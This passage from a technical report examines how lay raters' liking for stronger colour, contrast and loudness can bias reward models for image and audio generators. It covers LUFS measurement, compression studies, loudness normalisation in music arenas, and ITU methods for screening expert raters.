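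The gap between the two peaks was small. It was statistically significant for the pictures with depth but not for the flat ones, which supplied only a fifth of the ratings and so gave a weaker test. Kuijsters and colleagues explain the gap by saying that stronger colour makes neighbouring objects easier to tell apart, which viewers value even when the scene looks less true to life. Raising chroma further eventually removes this advantage, because a screen has a limited range of colours. At high chroma some pixels reach the limit and the differences between them disappear, as with the folds of the red coat described earlier.

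The peak in ratings also depends on the picture. In *Naturalness and Image Quality*, De Ridder (1996) found that ratings rose and then fell with saturation at every lightness level he tried, but the preference for extra colour weakened as the pictures got darker. Kalenova, Toivanen and Bochko report that the best-liked version was close to the original for some scenes and far from it for others. Fernandez and Fairchild (2002) report that people's preferences vary much less when the picture contains a face. A boost that goes unnoticed in a landscape might therefore look wrong in a portrait.

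The liking for strong colour extends beyond photographs to paintings. Laeng, Øvervoll and Ala-Pettersen (2025), in *Original art paintings are chosen over their “color-rotated” versions*, stretched or compressed the range of saturation in 22 abstract paintings. In their laboratory, 30 psychology students saw each original beside a version with 15% more or 15% less colour contrast, and chose the one they preferred. The students tended to choose the stronger colour whether or not it was the painter's. They chose the boosted version over the original in 819 of 1,277 choices (64%), and the original over the weakened version in 855 of 1,305 (66%).

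Many of those choices may have come from people who could not have said what had changed. In a separate online test, 28 people judged whether two versions of a painting were identical or different, and they spotted a 15% change in only about 31% of trials. If everyone who noticed the change chose the stronger colour and everyone else guessed, the boosted version would receive about 66% of choices, close to the laboratory result. But the online viewers never called two identical paintings different, which suggests that they answered "different" only when they were sure. Some who answered "identical" may still have had a vague impression of richer colour.

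### Contrast and sharpening

Brightness contrast, the difference between light and dark areas, seems to work similarly. Kuijsters and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with black-and-white pictures in which people preferred more contrast than the original had, even though they realised it looked somewhat unnatural.

*Quality Evaluation of Contrast-Enhanced Images* (Kadyrova and Pedersen, 2026) tested four automatic methods of raising contrast on 30 photographs. Thirty people with no experience of judging image quality, nearly all from Kazakhstan, compared the versions in pairs in a dark room and picked the one they thought was of higher quality. Nobody told them that the originals were included.

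| Version | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|
| CLAHE | 0.177 |
| Retinex | 0.095 |
| Original | −0.050 |
| AGCWD | −0.052 |
| FCCE | −0.170 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the best method, CLAHE, would beat the original in about 56% of comparisons, so the preference was real but mild. The worst method, FCCE, lost to the original, and Kadyrova and Pedersen attribute this to probable over-enhancement and the resulting artefacts. They also cite an experiment by Azimian and colleagues in which 15 viewers agreed on when a picture had been enhanced too far. Untrained people evidently can object to over-enhancement, at least when it is obvious enough.

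Sharpening raises contrast at edges, which makes outlines look crisper. In *Perceived image contrast and observer preference*, Calabria (2000) changed lightness, chroma and sharpness in separate experiments, each with at least 32 viewers. Sharper or more colourful pictures appeared to have more contrast even when their darkest and lightest points stayed the same. In the published version of this work, Calabria and Fairchild found that liking rose with perceived contrast up to an optimum and then fell. This suggests that liking for sharpening also rises and then falls, and that the effects of colour, contrast and sharpening can add up. A generator that raises all three a little may push perceived contrast past the optimum, even if no single change would.

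The evidence on sharpness is otherwise thinner, and some of it concerns too little sharpness rather than too much. *Image Quality and the Aesthetic Judgment of Photographs* tested pictures with degraded contrast, sharpness and grain, and found that people liked a picture less with each degradation added. This shows that viewers dislike poor sharpness, but not how much extra sharpness they would accept.

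Viewers don't always prefer more contrast. Gershoni and Kobayashi (2006), in *How We Look at Photographs*, asked people to rate versions of black-and-white Ansel Adams photographs with different contrast on a five-point scale, without saying which was the original. Viewers generally preferred contrast close to the original, and their liking fell steadily as the contrast went up. Adams was famous for the care he took over his prints, so his originals may already have had the contrast viewers like most.

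Averages also hide large differences between people. In *Individual Contrast Preferences in Natural Images*, Cherepkova, Amirshahi and Pedersen (2024) showed viewers each mountain photograph at three levels of contrast and asked them to choose one. They then offered three more levels based on that choice, and repeated this until the viewer settled. They excluded three unreliable participants, which left 22 people's preferences for 499 pictures. These participants fell into three groups: one preferred lower contrast, one roughly natural contrast and one higher contrast. Kadyrova and Pedersen also found groups with different favourites among their 30 viewers, one of whom, a woman, preferred the originals.

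### A worked example with invented numbers

A mild preference for extra colour is harmless if a developer simply gives people the amount they like. The trouble starts when the reward model learns the direction of the preference but not its limit. The following example is invented, although its two peaks match the quality and naturalness ratings that Kuijsters and colleagues collected. Let s be the number that multiplies a picture's saturation, so that s = 1 is the natural picture, and suppose that

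lay liking = −10(s − 1.2)²

expert liking = −10(s − 1)²

Lay raters most like pictures with a 20% boost, while experts prefer the natural picture. If the liking scores are treated as Bradley–Terry scores, the share of raters who prefer a picture boosted by a factor of s to the natural one is σ(liking at s − liking at 1), where σ is the logistic function.

Before reward training, the generator makes pictures with s close to 1, so lay raters compare those pictures. At s = 1, their liking rises with slope −20 × (1 − 1.2) = 4. A reward model that is trained only on these votes and continues the trend in a straight line gives a picture the reward 4(s − 1).

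| s | Reward | Lay share the reward predicts | Actual lay share | Expert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 60% | 57% | 48% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 69% | 60% | 40% |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 77% | 57% | 29% |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| 1.6 | 2.4 | 92% | 23% | 3% |
| 1.8 | 3.2 | 96% | 4% | 0.2% |

*Shares are of raters who prefer the boosted picture to the natural one.*

Training moves the generator up this scale because the reward keeps rising. The penalty on drift will stop it somewhere, but the stopping point depends on the penalty's weight, not on where liking peaks. At s = 1.8 the reward is the highest in the table and predicts that 96% of lay raters will prefer the boosted picture, but only 4% do.

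The choice of raters changes the verdict only between s = 1 and s = 1.4. At 1.3, a lay panel would approve the boost by 57% to 43%, and an expert panel would reject it by 71% to 29%, so whoever decides whether to release that generator needs to know whose judgement matters. Above 1.4, both panels would reject the boost, though experts would do so by a larger margin and would need fewer votes to make the result clear. The garish pictures at 1.8 come from the reward model's extrapolation to pictures unlike any that the raters compared, so they are not evidence that lay raters have bad taste.

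Replacing the lay raters with experts would help less than one might expect. The experts' liking is flat at s = 1, so the reward model would learn almost nothing about colour from their votes on pictures close to natural. It wouldn't steer the generator towards garish pictures, but it also wouldn't correct a generator that moved towards them for some other reason. Mixing the two panels equally would halve the slope to 2, but the reward would still rise without limit as s increased.

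Showing lay raters a wider range of pictures would do more. If the pairs included pictures at 1.6 and 1.8, and the model could fit a curve, it would learn from the votes where liking peaks, and training would move the generator towards 1.2. Collecting fresh votes during training has a similar effect. Lay liking has a slope of −2 at s = 1.3, so once the generator has reached that point, training on new votes would reduce the colour. A real disagreement would remain, since at 1.2, 60% of lay raters and 40% of experts prefer the boosted picture to the natural one.

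### How well real preferences fit the example

The invented starting slope is realistic. In the laboratory test of paintings by Laeng and colleagues, a vote of 819 to 458 gives a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.58. Dividing that by the 15% boost gives a slope of 3.9, almost exactly the invented figure. The comparison is loose, since they stretched the range of saturation in each painting instead of multiplying every pixel's saturation, but it shows that ordinary votes can produce a slope of this size.

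The invented lay raters' turning point fits the evidence less well. Laeng and colleagues also tested larger changes online, with 48 people each assigned to one size of change. Viewers preferred the boosted version to the original at 15%, 30% and even 45%, where the invented raters would already have turned against it. Viewers may accept larger boosts in abstract paintings because there is no sky or skin to look wrong. The researchers tested nothing above 45%, and only speculate that a larger boost would put people off.

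Even so, viewers' liking for stronger colour seems to have been levelling off. Judging by the published effect sizes, they chose the stronger colour in roughly 62% of pairs with a 15% change, 72% with a 30% change and 75% with a 45% change. These figures combine boosted and weakened versions. A linear reward fitted to the first figure would predict about 81% at a 45% change, so it would overstate people's liking well before they turned against the boost.

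Whether a push towards colour does harm depends on how colourful the generator's pictures already are. That may be why HPSv2 training spoiled BrushNet's pictures but improved FLUX.1 Fill's. BrushNet may have started near the peak of the curve and FLUX.1 Fill below it. Shen, Yuan and colleagues did not measure where the peak lay, so this explanation is only plausible.

A real reward model's score need not keep rising in a straight line. Beyond the pictures the model was trained on, the score might level off or even, by luck, start to fall, but there is little reason to expect it to fall in the right place. Kadyrova and Pedersen compared 21 automatic quality scores with their viewers' choices, and none followed the choices well across the whole set. These scores included MANIQA, which rewarded broken structure in the tests described earlier, and a predictor of attractiveness. The best performer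 did better within single scenes than across the set, so a score may rank versions of one picture reasonably well but be unreliable for comparing different pictures.

The expert curve is the weakest part of the example, because none of the colour and contrast experiments described here compared photographers with lay viewers. Kuijsters and colleagues found the gap between 1.0 and 1.2 by asking the same 20 people two questions, one about quality and the other about naturalness. Asking lay raters which picture looks more natural might therefore give some of the restraint that experts are supposed to supply, and this is worth testing before anyone pays for an expert panel.

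Experts may not all want natural colour, either. Cherepkova and colleagues found that their 37 participants, 25 of whom had a background in photography or image processing, divided into groups with different tastes, but they did not compare these 25 with the others. Kim (2017), in *Creative Community Demystified*, analysed more than half a million projects on Behance, a website where designers, illustrators and photographers show their work, and found that those with greyscale colours attracted fewer "appreciations", the site's version of a like. This suggests that creative professionals respond to colour too, but it is weak evidence about saturation because grey projects may differ from colourful ones in many other ways. For some professionals the peak may lie above 1, which would narrow the band in which the two panels disagree.

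### Screens, viewing time and side-by-side display

Test conditions can make the preference look stronger or weaker than it would be in everyday use. For online panels, the most obvious problem is differences between screens. In *Harmonious Color Pairings*, Forni, Darmon and Benzaquen (2026) kept saturation and lightness fixed in their online survey and varied only hue, because hue differs less from one device to another.

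In the invented example, suppose that a dull screen reduces saturation by 15% and that liking depends on the colour that reaches the eye. A lay rater using that screen would prefer a picture with s = 1.41, since 1.41 × 0.85 is about 1.2. On a normal screen, that picture lies just beyond the band of disagreement, and even lay raters would slightly prefer the natural version. A screen set to vivid colours would lower the preferred value to about 1.04. People may get used to their own screens, which would reduce both shifts.

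For the same 15% change, Laeng and colleagues found a slightly larger effect on the calibrated laboratory screen than online (0.29 against 0.24, where 0 means no effect), so poor screens did not create the preference. Uncontrolled screens seem to have added noise to the result more than they inflated it.

Side-by-side display is a more plausible cause. In another experiment, Laeng and colleagues rotated all the colours of the same paintings around the colour wheel, which changed the hues and tended to reduce the contrast between them. Thirty-one students without art training first rated each version alone. The original scored 4.42 out of 7 and the altered versions scored 4.29, 4.38 and 4.60. None of these differences was significant. Two months later, 20 of the students saw all four versions of each painting together and picked the best. They chose the original nearly twice as often as any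 other version.

The students took the second test on their own computers and not everyone replied, so more than the display had changed. But eye tracking in the laboratory supports the same interpretation. When two versions appeared together, people looked more often and for longer at the one with stronger colour contrast. Laeng and colleagues suspect that such choices partly reflect which picture caught the eye. They warn against relying on forced choices alone to measure what people like, as reward models mostly do.

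Viewers in the study by Kuijsters and colleagues rated one picture at a time and still gave their highest quality ratings to a boosted version, so side-by-side display can't account for the whole preference. Comparison also doesn't always favour the stronger picture. Cuciurean-Zapan (1997), in *Preferred lightness and chromatic image contrast reproduction*, found that people at first preferred an increase in lightness and colour contrast but preferred a decrease after a further comparison, which suggests that their first choice had gone further than they wanted.

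Rating tasks allow little time for that second thought. Participants in Cherepkova and colleagues' study took about one second, on average, to choose between three pictures. Longer viewing does not guarantee a more restrained choice, because the students who preferred the boosted paintings in the laboratory had looked at each pair for ten seconds. Chamberlain and Pepperell (2020) note that laboratory studies of art rarely let people look for more than a minute. Such short experiments can show that people prefer a boosted picture at first sight, but someone who hangs the picture on a wall, or sees hundreds in the same style, may come to prefer the more muted version.

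## How lay liking for loudness can be exploited

Loudness is the closest equivalent in sound to strong colour in pictures. When people hear two copies of the same recording, they tend to think the slightly louder one sounds better. But listeners can remove the difference with the volume control, so preferring the louder copy doesn't show that its sound is better.

### Why the louder copy sounds better

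Human hearing is less sensitive to bass and treble than to the middle of the range, and for bass the gap widens as sounds get quieter. Equal-loudness contours describe this by giving, for each frequency, the level at which a pure tone sounds as loud as a 1,000 Hz reference tone. In ISO 226, the international standard for these contours, a 100 Hz tone must be about 64 dB to sound as loud as a 40 dB reference tone, a difference of 24 dB. To match an 80 dB reference tone, it must be about 92 dB, a difference of only 12 dB.

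Over that range, a 28 dB rise in the bass tone matches the loudness gained from a 40 dB rise in the reference tone. Turning a recording up by 3 dB therefore makes the bass seem a little over 4 dB stronger, so the copy sounds fuller as well as louder. The curves change shape much less in the treble, but faint high sounds become audible. Listeners tend to report these changes as better quality.

Listeners may not realise that the volume has changed. Ronan, Sazdov and Ward (2014), in *Loudness Normalisation*, review experiments in which people detected a difference of 0.5 dB within one recording and 1.24 dB between different recordings. In a home setting, listeners called the sound noticeably louder only after a rise of about 2.9 dB. The same review cites a report that even expert listeners heard more space and depth in signals that were only 0.2 dB louder.

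*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether listeners prefer louder generated speech. Fifteen listeners judged pairs of clips from a set of 60, of which 12 differed only in level. They chose the louder copy in those pairs, which was 6 dB louder, 61.2% of the time, counting ties as half a vote. The 12 pairs imply only about 90 judgements, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance. The quieter copies were also very quiet, so some listeners may have chosen the louder ones because they were easier to hear.

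### Measuring loudness in LUFS

The standard unit for the loudness of a recording is LUFS, short for "loudness units relative to full scale". Full scale is the largest value that a digital file can hold, so ordinary recordings have negative loudness values. ITU's *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023), also known as BS.1770, sets out the calculation. It calls the unit LKFS, which Fora Soft, a software company, confirms is the same thing. The calculation has four steps:

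1. Filter the sound. One filter raises the treble by up to 4 dB to imitate the acoustic effect of the listener's head, and another cuts the low bass.
2. Square the filtered signal and average it over time. This gives a power, z, for each channel.
3. Add up the channels and convert the total to decibels: loudness = −0.691 + 10 log₁₀(sum of G × z). The weight G is 1 for the left and right channels of a stereo recording and 1.41 for surround channels.
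4. Leave out the quiet parts. Apply the formula to overlapping blocks of 400 milliseconds and drop any block below −70 LUFS. Work out the loudness of the rest, then drop any block more than 10 LUFS below that. The average power of the remaining blocks gives the final figure.

Turning a recording up by 1 dB raises its measured loudness by 1 LUFS. The measurement excludes silence, which matters for clips with pauses. Otherwise, ten seconds of music at −16 LUFS followed by ten seconds of silence would measure about −19 LUFS, and anyone who turned the clip up to compensate would play the music 3 dB too loud.

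Before adopting the method, the ITU had listeners adjust the level of broadcast clips until they sounded as loud as a reference. An early single-channel version of the measure predicted their settings with a correlation of 0.982. The measure's filters stay the same at every playback level, but the ear's sensitivity changes, so two clips with equal LUFS may still differ slightly in loudness when played quietly. LUFS also doesn't measure distortion.

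### Turning a sound up and compressing it

Turning a recording up by 3 dB multiplies every sample by 1.41, so the difference in level between loud and quiet passages stays the same. Dynamic range compression reduces that difference. A compressor turns the sound down whenever it rises above a chosen threshold. At a ratio of 1.8:1, a drum hit 9 dB above the threshold comes out 5 dB above it. A limiter uses a higher ratio, and at 10:1 the same hit comes out 0.9 dB above. The engineer can then turn the whole recording up until the peaks return to their original level, which leaves the average level higher than before.

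People often confuse the two because a digital file has a maximum level, called full scale. If a song measures −16 LUFS and its peaks already reach full scale, a producer cannot simply turn it up by 3 dB to reach −13 LUFS. The producer has to hold the peaks down with a limiter or let them clip, which cuts off the tops of the waves and distorts the song. A generator trained towards louder output faces the same limit.

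*The Loudness War* (Vickers, 2010) uses game theory to examine how record companies got into a contest of this kind. A company gains if its song is louder than those played before and after it. Once every company does the same, none has an advantage, but the songs are still damaged. The paper also presents evidence against the industry's belief that louder recordings sell better. Streaming services can remove the incentive by normalising loudness, which means turning every song up or down to a common LUFS value.

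### Do lay listeners like compression?

Croghan, Arehart and Kates (2012) separated the effect of loudness from that of compression. *Listener preferences for alternative dynamic-range-compressed audio configurations* (Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde, 2017) describes the experiment. Twenty-three people spent six hours comparing versions of a rock excerpt and a classical one, with six degrees of compression from none to heavy. The researchers equalised loudness in one set of versions and left it unequal in the other. Campbell and colleagues report that listeners preferred light compression to none when loudness differed, and mention no such preference when it was equal. Heavy compression made the music less pleasant and less popular in both sets, even when it was louder.

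Campbell and colleagues then ran a larger test with 130 listeners, 34 of whom were studying music or audio. They made 13 versions of a ten-second clip of a pop band, all at equal level, with one uncompressed and the others compressed or limited at different points in the mix. Listeners chose heavy limiting of the finished mix less often than chance would predict, and heavy compression of each instrument separately more often. They chose the uncompressed version about as often as chance. Campbell and colleagues conclude that people prefer moderate compression to none, but their counts don't support this, because listeners also chose the moderately compressed versions at close to chance rates.

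Commercial recordings gave a similar result. In *Perceptual effects of dynamic range compression in popular music*, Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen played 15 pairs of clips to 22 music students. Each pair contained an original release and a more compressed remaster, matched in loudness. The students preferred the original in 54.4% of trials, which is within the range expected by chance. When they heard the same pair again, they changed their answer 46% of the time. If they either had a fixed preference or guessed, they were guessing for about nine pairs in ten. The remasters may also have differed in other ways, such as the balance of bass and treble.

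Many listeners probably can't hear the compression. *Just Noticeable Difference for Dynamic Range Compression* describes a test that increased the limiting on a stereo mix until listeners could detect it. Amounts that engineers consider normal appeared to be inaudible at matched loudness. Ronan (2023) concluded from a series of experiments that untrained listeners generally don't hear the faults that extreme compression causes, while mastering engineers, who prepare recordings for release, hear them better. In *The Perception of Hyper-Compression by Mastering Engineers*, 20 such engineers heard the difference in an average of 17 of the 24 conditions. How audible the faults are also depends on the music.

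The evidence that lay listeners like compression itself is therefore weak once levels are matched. They like the extra level and mostly don't notice moderate compression, so they differ from experts more in what they detect than in what they like. However, Ronan, Sazdov and Ward describe a 1986 experiment in which people preferred compressed music only in noisy conditions, presumably because quiet passages stayed audible. A crowdworker in a busy room might prefer it for the same reason. The three preference tests used clips of 10 to 15 seconds, which are too short to show whether heavy compression becomes tiring.

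### How 3 dB gets into a reward model

Suppose that a generator produces two versions of a song, A at −16 LUFS and B at −13 LUFS. B is louder because a limiter has flattened the drum hits, which also caused slight clipping. In the speech test by Huo and colleagues, a 61.2% preference corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.46, or 0.076 per decibel if the effect grows evenly, so B's extra 3 dB is worth roughly 0.23. Assume that this applies to both lay raters and sound engineers. The other numbers are invented, including the effect of the damage, which lowers B's score by 0.05 with lay raters, who barely notice it, and by 0.8 with engineers.

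| Playback | Lay gap, B minus A | Lay votes for B | Engineer gap, B minus A | Engineer votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B 3 dB louder | +0.18 | 54% | −0.57 | 36% |
| Both at −16 LUFS | −0.05 | 49% | −0.80 | 31% |

A reward model fitted to the lay votes in the top row learns to score B higher. The advantage is small, but it can decide a close comparison. An improvement that would win 55% of votes at equal loudness corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20, and making the other clip 2.6 dB louder would cancel it out. As with colour, the reward may also keep rising at levels louder than the raters heard. Once the peaks reach full scale, the generator can raise the reward further only through more compression or clipping.

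Playing both versions at −16 LUFS removes the reward for being louder, but B's drum hits are still flat and its waves still clipped. Lay votes would penalise this damage too little for training to discourage it much. Engineers' votes would discourage it, and so might an automatic check of the gap between peak level and loudness. If both versions originally peaked at full scale, that gap is 16 dB in A and 13 dB in B. A gap that shrinks from one checkpoint to the next suggests that the generator is learning to compress.

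Clips scored by the reward model during training need the same loudness treatment as the clips people rated. A model fitted only to songs at −16 LUFS has learnt nothing about level, so its score for a song at −9 LUFS is unpredictable. Some automatic measures also depend on level. Fréchet Audio Distance, for example, measures how closely the statistics of generated music match those of real music. *BNMusic* (2025) reports that when only the loudness of the clips was changed, from −24 to −3 LUFS, the best scores occurred between −18 and −12 LUFS.

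AI judges of speech share the human bias towards loudness. Huo and colleagues tested five of them on the same sentences at different volumes, and all five favoured the copy that was 6 dB louder in 54% to 62% of comparisons. When the judges scored one clip at a time, the bias was weak or absent. Their written explanations didn't reveal it in the case of one judge, UniSRM, which never used a word for loudness in the explanations that the researchers checked. A speech generator trained on such comparisons could get a higher reward by speaking louder. Huo and colleagues recommend normalising loudness and trimming silence at both ends before using these judges. Developers can run the same check on any reward model by scoring one clip at several volumes.

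### Whether music arenas and datasets normalise loudness

Public arenas, where people vote on pairs of generated songs, differ in whether they normalise loudness. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does so in its Music Arena. According to the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), it adjusts tracks towards −16 LUFS and caps their peaks at 1 dB below full scale.

The cap could disadvantage songs with a wide dynamic range. A song at −20 LUFS with peaks 2 dB below full scale can rise by only 1 dB before reaching the cap. It would then play at −19 LUFS against a compressed rival at −16, unless the arena used a limiter to make up the difference, which would alter the song. A lower common value, such as −23 LUFS, avoids the problem because nearly every song needs turning down.

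*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the procedure of a separate platform, also named Music Arena. The platform hides the length of each track and delivers both at the same time, so that neither length nor generation speed influences the vote. The paper describes no step that equalises loudness. Listeners can vote after hearing four seconds of each track.

Such short listening would weaken normalisation even if the platform added it. Suppose the first half of a song is a verse at −22 LUFS and the second half is a chorus at −13.6, so the whole song measures −16. A heavily compressed song that stayed at −16 throughout would be 6 dB louder in the opening seconds. Researchers should therefore normalise the excerpt that people hear.

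How a dataset pairs its clips affects how much harm a bias towards louder clips can do. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) and *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) both report votes on music from several generators. If one generator usually produces louder files, playback without loudness matching would repeatedly favour it. The second study also offered no tie option, so loudness could decide a vote between two equally good clips. Each of the 300,000 pairs in *MusicRL* (2024) came from a single generator, so loudness differences within them are probably smaller and more random.

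Developers combine datasets, so a bias in one can spread. *TuneJury* (2026), for instance, presents a music reward model trained on about 17,500 human-rated pairs from several sources. High accuracy would not rule out a bias. *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (2026) describes a music preference model that relied partly on how closely a piece resembled pop. Reducing that reliance raised its accuracy only from 68.7% to 71.5%, so the problem would have been hard to detect from the original accuracy alone.

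Anyone with the audio that raters heard can test a dataset by measuring both clips in every pair and counting how often the louder one won. If it won too often, a developer can add the level difference to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c × (loudness of A − loudness of B))

The fitted value of c estimates the effect of loudness on votes, and the developer then trains the generator on r alone. The estimate is imperfect because louder clips may also be more compressed or come from better generators, and c will include some of the effect of those differences. New votes on clips matched for loudness are more reliable.

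## Deciding who counts as an expert

Mastering engineers hear damage from heavy compression that most untrained listeners miss, but the raters a study calls experts may not have comparable training. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model of the same name on 136,892 pairs of images and called the votes "expert comparisons". They recruited the annotators through a data-annotation company, and most had at least a college-level education. The annotators learned the task from written instructions, and inspectors checked their work. This gave them practice in annotation rather than training in photography or art.

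This kind of training has some value. Two annotators chose the same picture from a pair 65.3% of the time, and two researchers 71.2% of the time. The annotators' majority choice matched a researcher's choice in 73.4% of pairs, so the majority agreed with a researcher about as often as two researchers agreed with each other. But AI researchers set that standard. Xu and colleagues also tested ImageReward on prompts from annotators who agreed with them more than the other annotators did, so its accuracy of 65.1% shows how well it predicts the choices of people who share their judgement.

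Other studies use "expert" for quite different people. De Oliveira and colleagues used audio experts, while TTA-Bench and AudioEval, two evaluations of generated sound, used music-school panels. In speech research, expert listeners are most often the system's own developers, according to the survey *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (last revised November 2026). Developers are good at tracing a fault to its cause. They know, for instance, that a mispronounced word seldom comes from the part of the program that produces the final sound wave. But the survey calls them biased listeners, and researchers rarely publish the developers' verdicts.

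Speech professionals don't necessarily hear differences better than other listeners. In the 2019 Blizzard Challenge, a regular comparison of text-to-speech programs, speech experts rated one program as natural as recorded speech, but the other groups of listeners did not. There may have been too few experts to confirm a small difference. The survey also describes a 2024 conversational speech contest judged by ten "professional" listeners, who ranked the organiser's own system first. The survey calls this result somewhat suspicious.

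### Lay raters differ too

Speech researchers often recruit crowdworkers through Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, websites that offer people small paid tasks. The 2012 Blizzard Challenge used many listeners from Mechanical Turk, who were less reliable than some of its other listener groups.

App users give each picture much less time. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) describe a benchmark by their company, Rapidata, which collects votes through mobile apps. The benchmark gathered over two million votes on 4,512 generated images from 144,292 people in 145 countries. A session of up to three comparisons took 12.5 seconds on average. Rapidata slowed down anyone who answered too fast and mixed in questions with an obvious answer, which can catch inattention but not a lack of training. The paper reports the voters' age, gender and location, which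 can't show how many of them, if any, are photographers.

Even these hurried voters could report faults when asked. They were asked which image they preferred and, separately, which looked more plausible and had fewer odd or impossible-looking things. Of four generators, Stable Diffusion ranked last on preference but second on plausibility, and DALL-E 3 ranked the reverse. The differences were small. By the fitted scores, Stable Diffusion would win about 48% of votes against DALL-E 3 on preference and 51% on plausibility. Still, each figure is based on more than 100,000 votes, so lay viewers' verdicts seem to depend partly on whether the question mentions faults.

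Volunteers on public arenas, such as the music arenas described earlier, presumably vote because they are interested in generators. They have probably heard more generated songs than most listeners, and some may be musicians, so their votes do not represent the general public's opinions well.

### What the ITU requires

The ITU's standards offer ways to check a rater's ability without relying on a job title. *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), or BS.1116, covers audio faults too slight to notice without careful testing. BS.1534 is the ITU's MUSHRA standard. *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), or BT.500, covers pictures. *Subjective assessment of video quality using expert viewing protocol* (2017), or BT.2095, set out a quicker test for video, but the ITU withdrew it as a separate document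 in April 2020. A new study should therefore use BT.500, which the ITU lists as in force.

| Standard | Who may rate | Panel size | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS.1116 | Experts only | About 20 | Listeners who can't pick out the hidden original |
| BS.1534 (MUSHRA) | Experienced listeners | About 20 | Listeners who can't tell clips apart, contradict themselves or misjudge the hidden copies |
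| BT.500 | Experts or non-experts | At least 15 | Erratic non-experts |
| BT.2095 (withdrawn) | Experts only | At least 9 | Viewers who disagree with the panel |

BS.1116 makes listeners prove their ability during the test itself. In each trial, the listener hears the original, labelled A, and two more clips, B and C, one of which is the original again. The listener grades B and C from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible), and has to treat any difference from A as a fault. The analyst then subtracts the hidden original's grade from the processed copy's grade. Someone who hears the fault produces mostly negative differences, while a guesser's differences average about zero. A one-sided t-test separates the two:

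t = mean difference / (standard deviation / √number of trials)

If a listener's differences over 12 trials average −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.9, then t is −1.92. Someone who was guessing would get a t below −1.80 only 5% of the time, so this listener's grades count. The analyst leaves easy items out of this calculation because a listener could pass on those alone while guessing at the subtle faults.

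The ITU calls it "never justifiable" to remove a listener for disagreeing with the average. This rule keeps the rare listener who hears a fault everyone else misses.

MUSHRA listeners have to tell clips apart and also give similar marks when the same clip comes round again. ITU's *Methods for Assessor Screening* (2014) measures the first ability for each listener as

discrimination = variation between marks for different clips / variation between repeated marks for the same clip

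Suppose each listener rates a clean clip and a damaged clip twice. A listener who gives the clean clip 80 and 78 and the damaged one 40 and 44 scores 274 on the first measure. A listener who gives the clean clip 60 and 30 and the damaged one 50 and 25 scores 0.15. The second measure, reliability, compares the variation between a listener's repeated marks with the typical spread of marks across the panel. Listeners must pass on both measures, and the analyst sets the pass marks by shuffling each listener's marks 150 times to see what scores chance alone would produce.

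When this method is used on generated media, a listener who hears distortion but doesn't mind it may give both clips the same mark and so seem unable to tell them apart. BS.1116 avoids this problem by requiring listeners to mark every difference as a fault.

BT.500 relies more on description than on proof. It defines an expert as someone with expertise in the artefacts that the system may introduce. It also bars anyone closely involved in developing the system, which would rule out most of the "expert" listeners in speech research. Viewers normally take tests of eyesight and colour vision first. In small panels of non-experts, the analyst also counts how many of a viewer's marks lie far above the panel's average (P) and far below it (Q), and rejects the viewer if

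(P + Q) / all marks > 5% and |P − Q| / (P + Q) < 30%

A viewer must be excluded if four of their 100 marks are far too high and four are far too low, but can be kept if all eight are far too low, because consistent strictness reflects a different use of the scale rather than carelessness.

BT.2095 was meant for when there was too little time or money for a full test. It didn't require eye tests, on the assumption that qualified people would not need them. It also suggested rejecting any expert whose marks correlated below 0.75 with the panel's average, which could remove the kind of person BS.1116 protects. In trials, nine experts ranked video clips in nearly the same order as 18 did, but the ITU treated such results as preliminary.

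Sound and picture researchers tend to choose different kinds of raters. *Assessor Selection Process for Evaluation of Audiovisual Content* (2022) notes that early studies of 360-degree video used at least 15 or 24 untrained viewers, while audio testing requires at least 20 experienced listeners. A sound test that follows the standards will therefore exclude many of the lay listeners whose hearing this report examines.

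### Choosing the raters

Job titles are a reasonable starting point for finding experts, but raters' performance should decide whether their ratings count as expert. The pairings below are informed guesses based on what people in each craft practise.

| Fault | Whom to recruit | How to plant the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strong colour | Colourist, who adjusts colour in film or photographs | Raise the chroma of a natural photograph |
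| Waxy skin | Portrait retoucher | Smooth the skin in a sharp portrait |
| Clipping | Mastering engineer | Cut off the peaks of a recording, then match the loudness |
| Flat or dragging phrasing | Actor for speech, performing musician for music | Reduce the changes in pitch, or stretch the pauses |
| Overfull arrangement | Orchestrator | Add parts to a written score and record both versions |

1. Match the craft to the fault. ITU (2023) wants expert listeners to be thoroughly familiar with the types of fault they will meet. Someone who is expert enough for one test may not be for another, and a retoucher may have no better ear for clipping than anyone else. Leave out people who helped to build the generator.

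2. Test detection on planted faults. Take pictures or recordings that are free of the fault, make copies that have it at several strengths, and ask which version has the fault, not which is better. A guesser gets 15 or more of 20 such pairs right only about 2% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark if none of the pairs is too easy. The test teaches people what to look for, so a study that compares two panels should run it after the main ratings. This means paying some experts whose ratings won't count. Keep the lay raters whatever their scores, because the study needs to know how many of them notice the fault.

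3. Test repeatability on hidden duplicates. Show some pairs twice, well apart and with the sides swapped, which exposes anyone who always picks the left. If a rater either has a fixed preference or guesses, and gives the same answer to a share m of the duplicates, the preference is fixed for 2m − 1 of them. A rater who repeats 80% of answers is therefore sure about 60% of the pairs. Choose duplicates with a clear difference, since anyone may waver between near-equals. Remove raters for contradicting themselves, but not for contradicting the panel.

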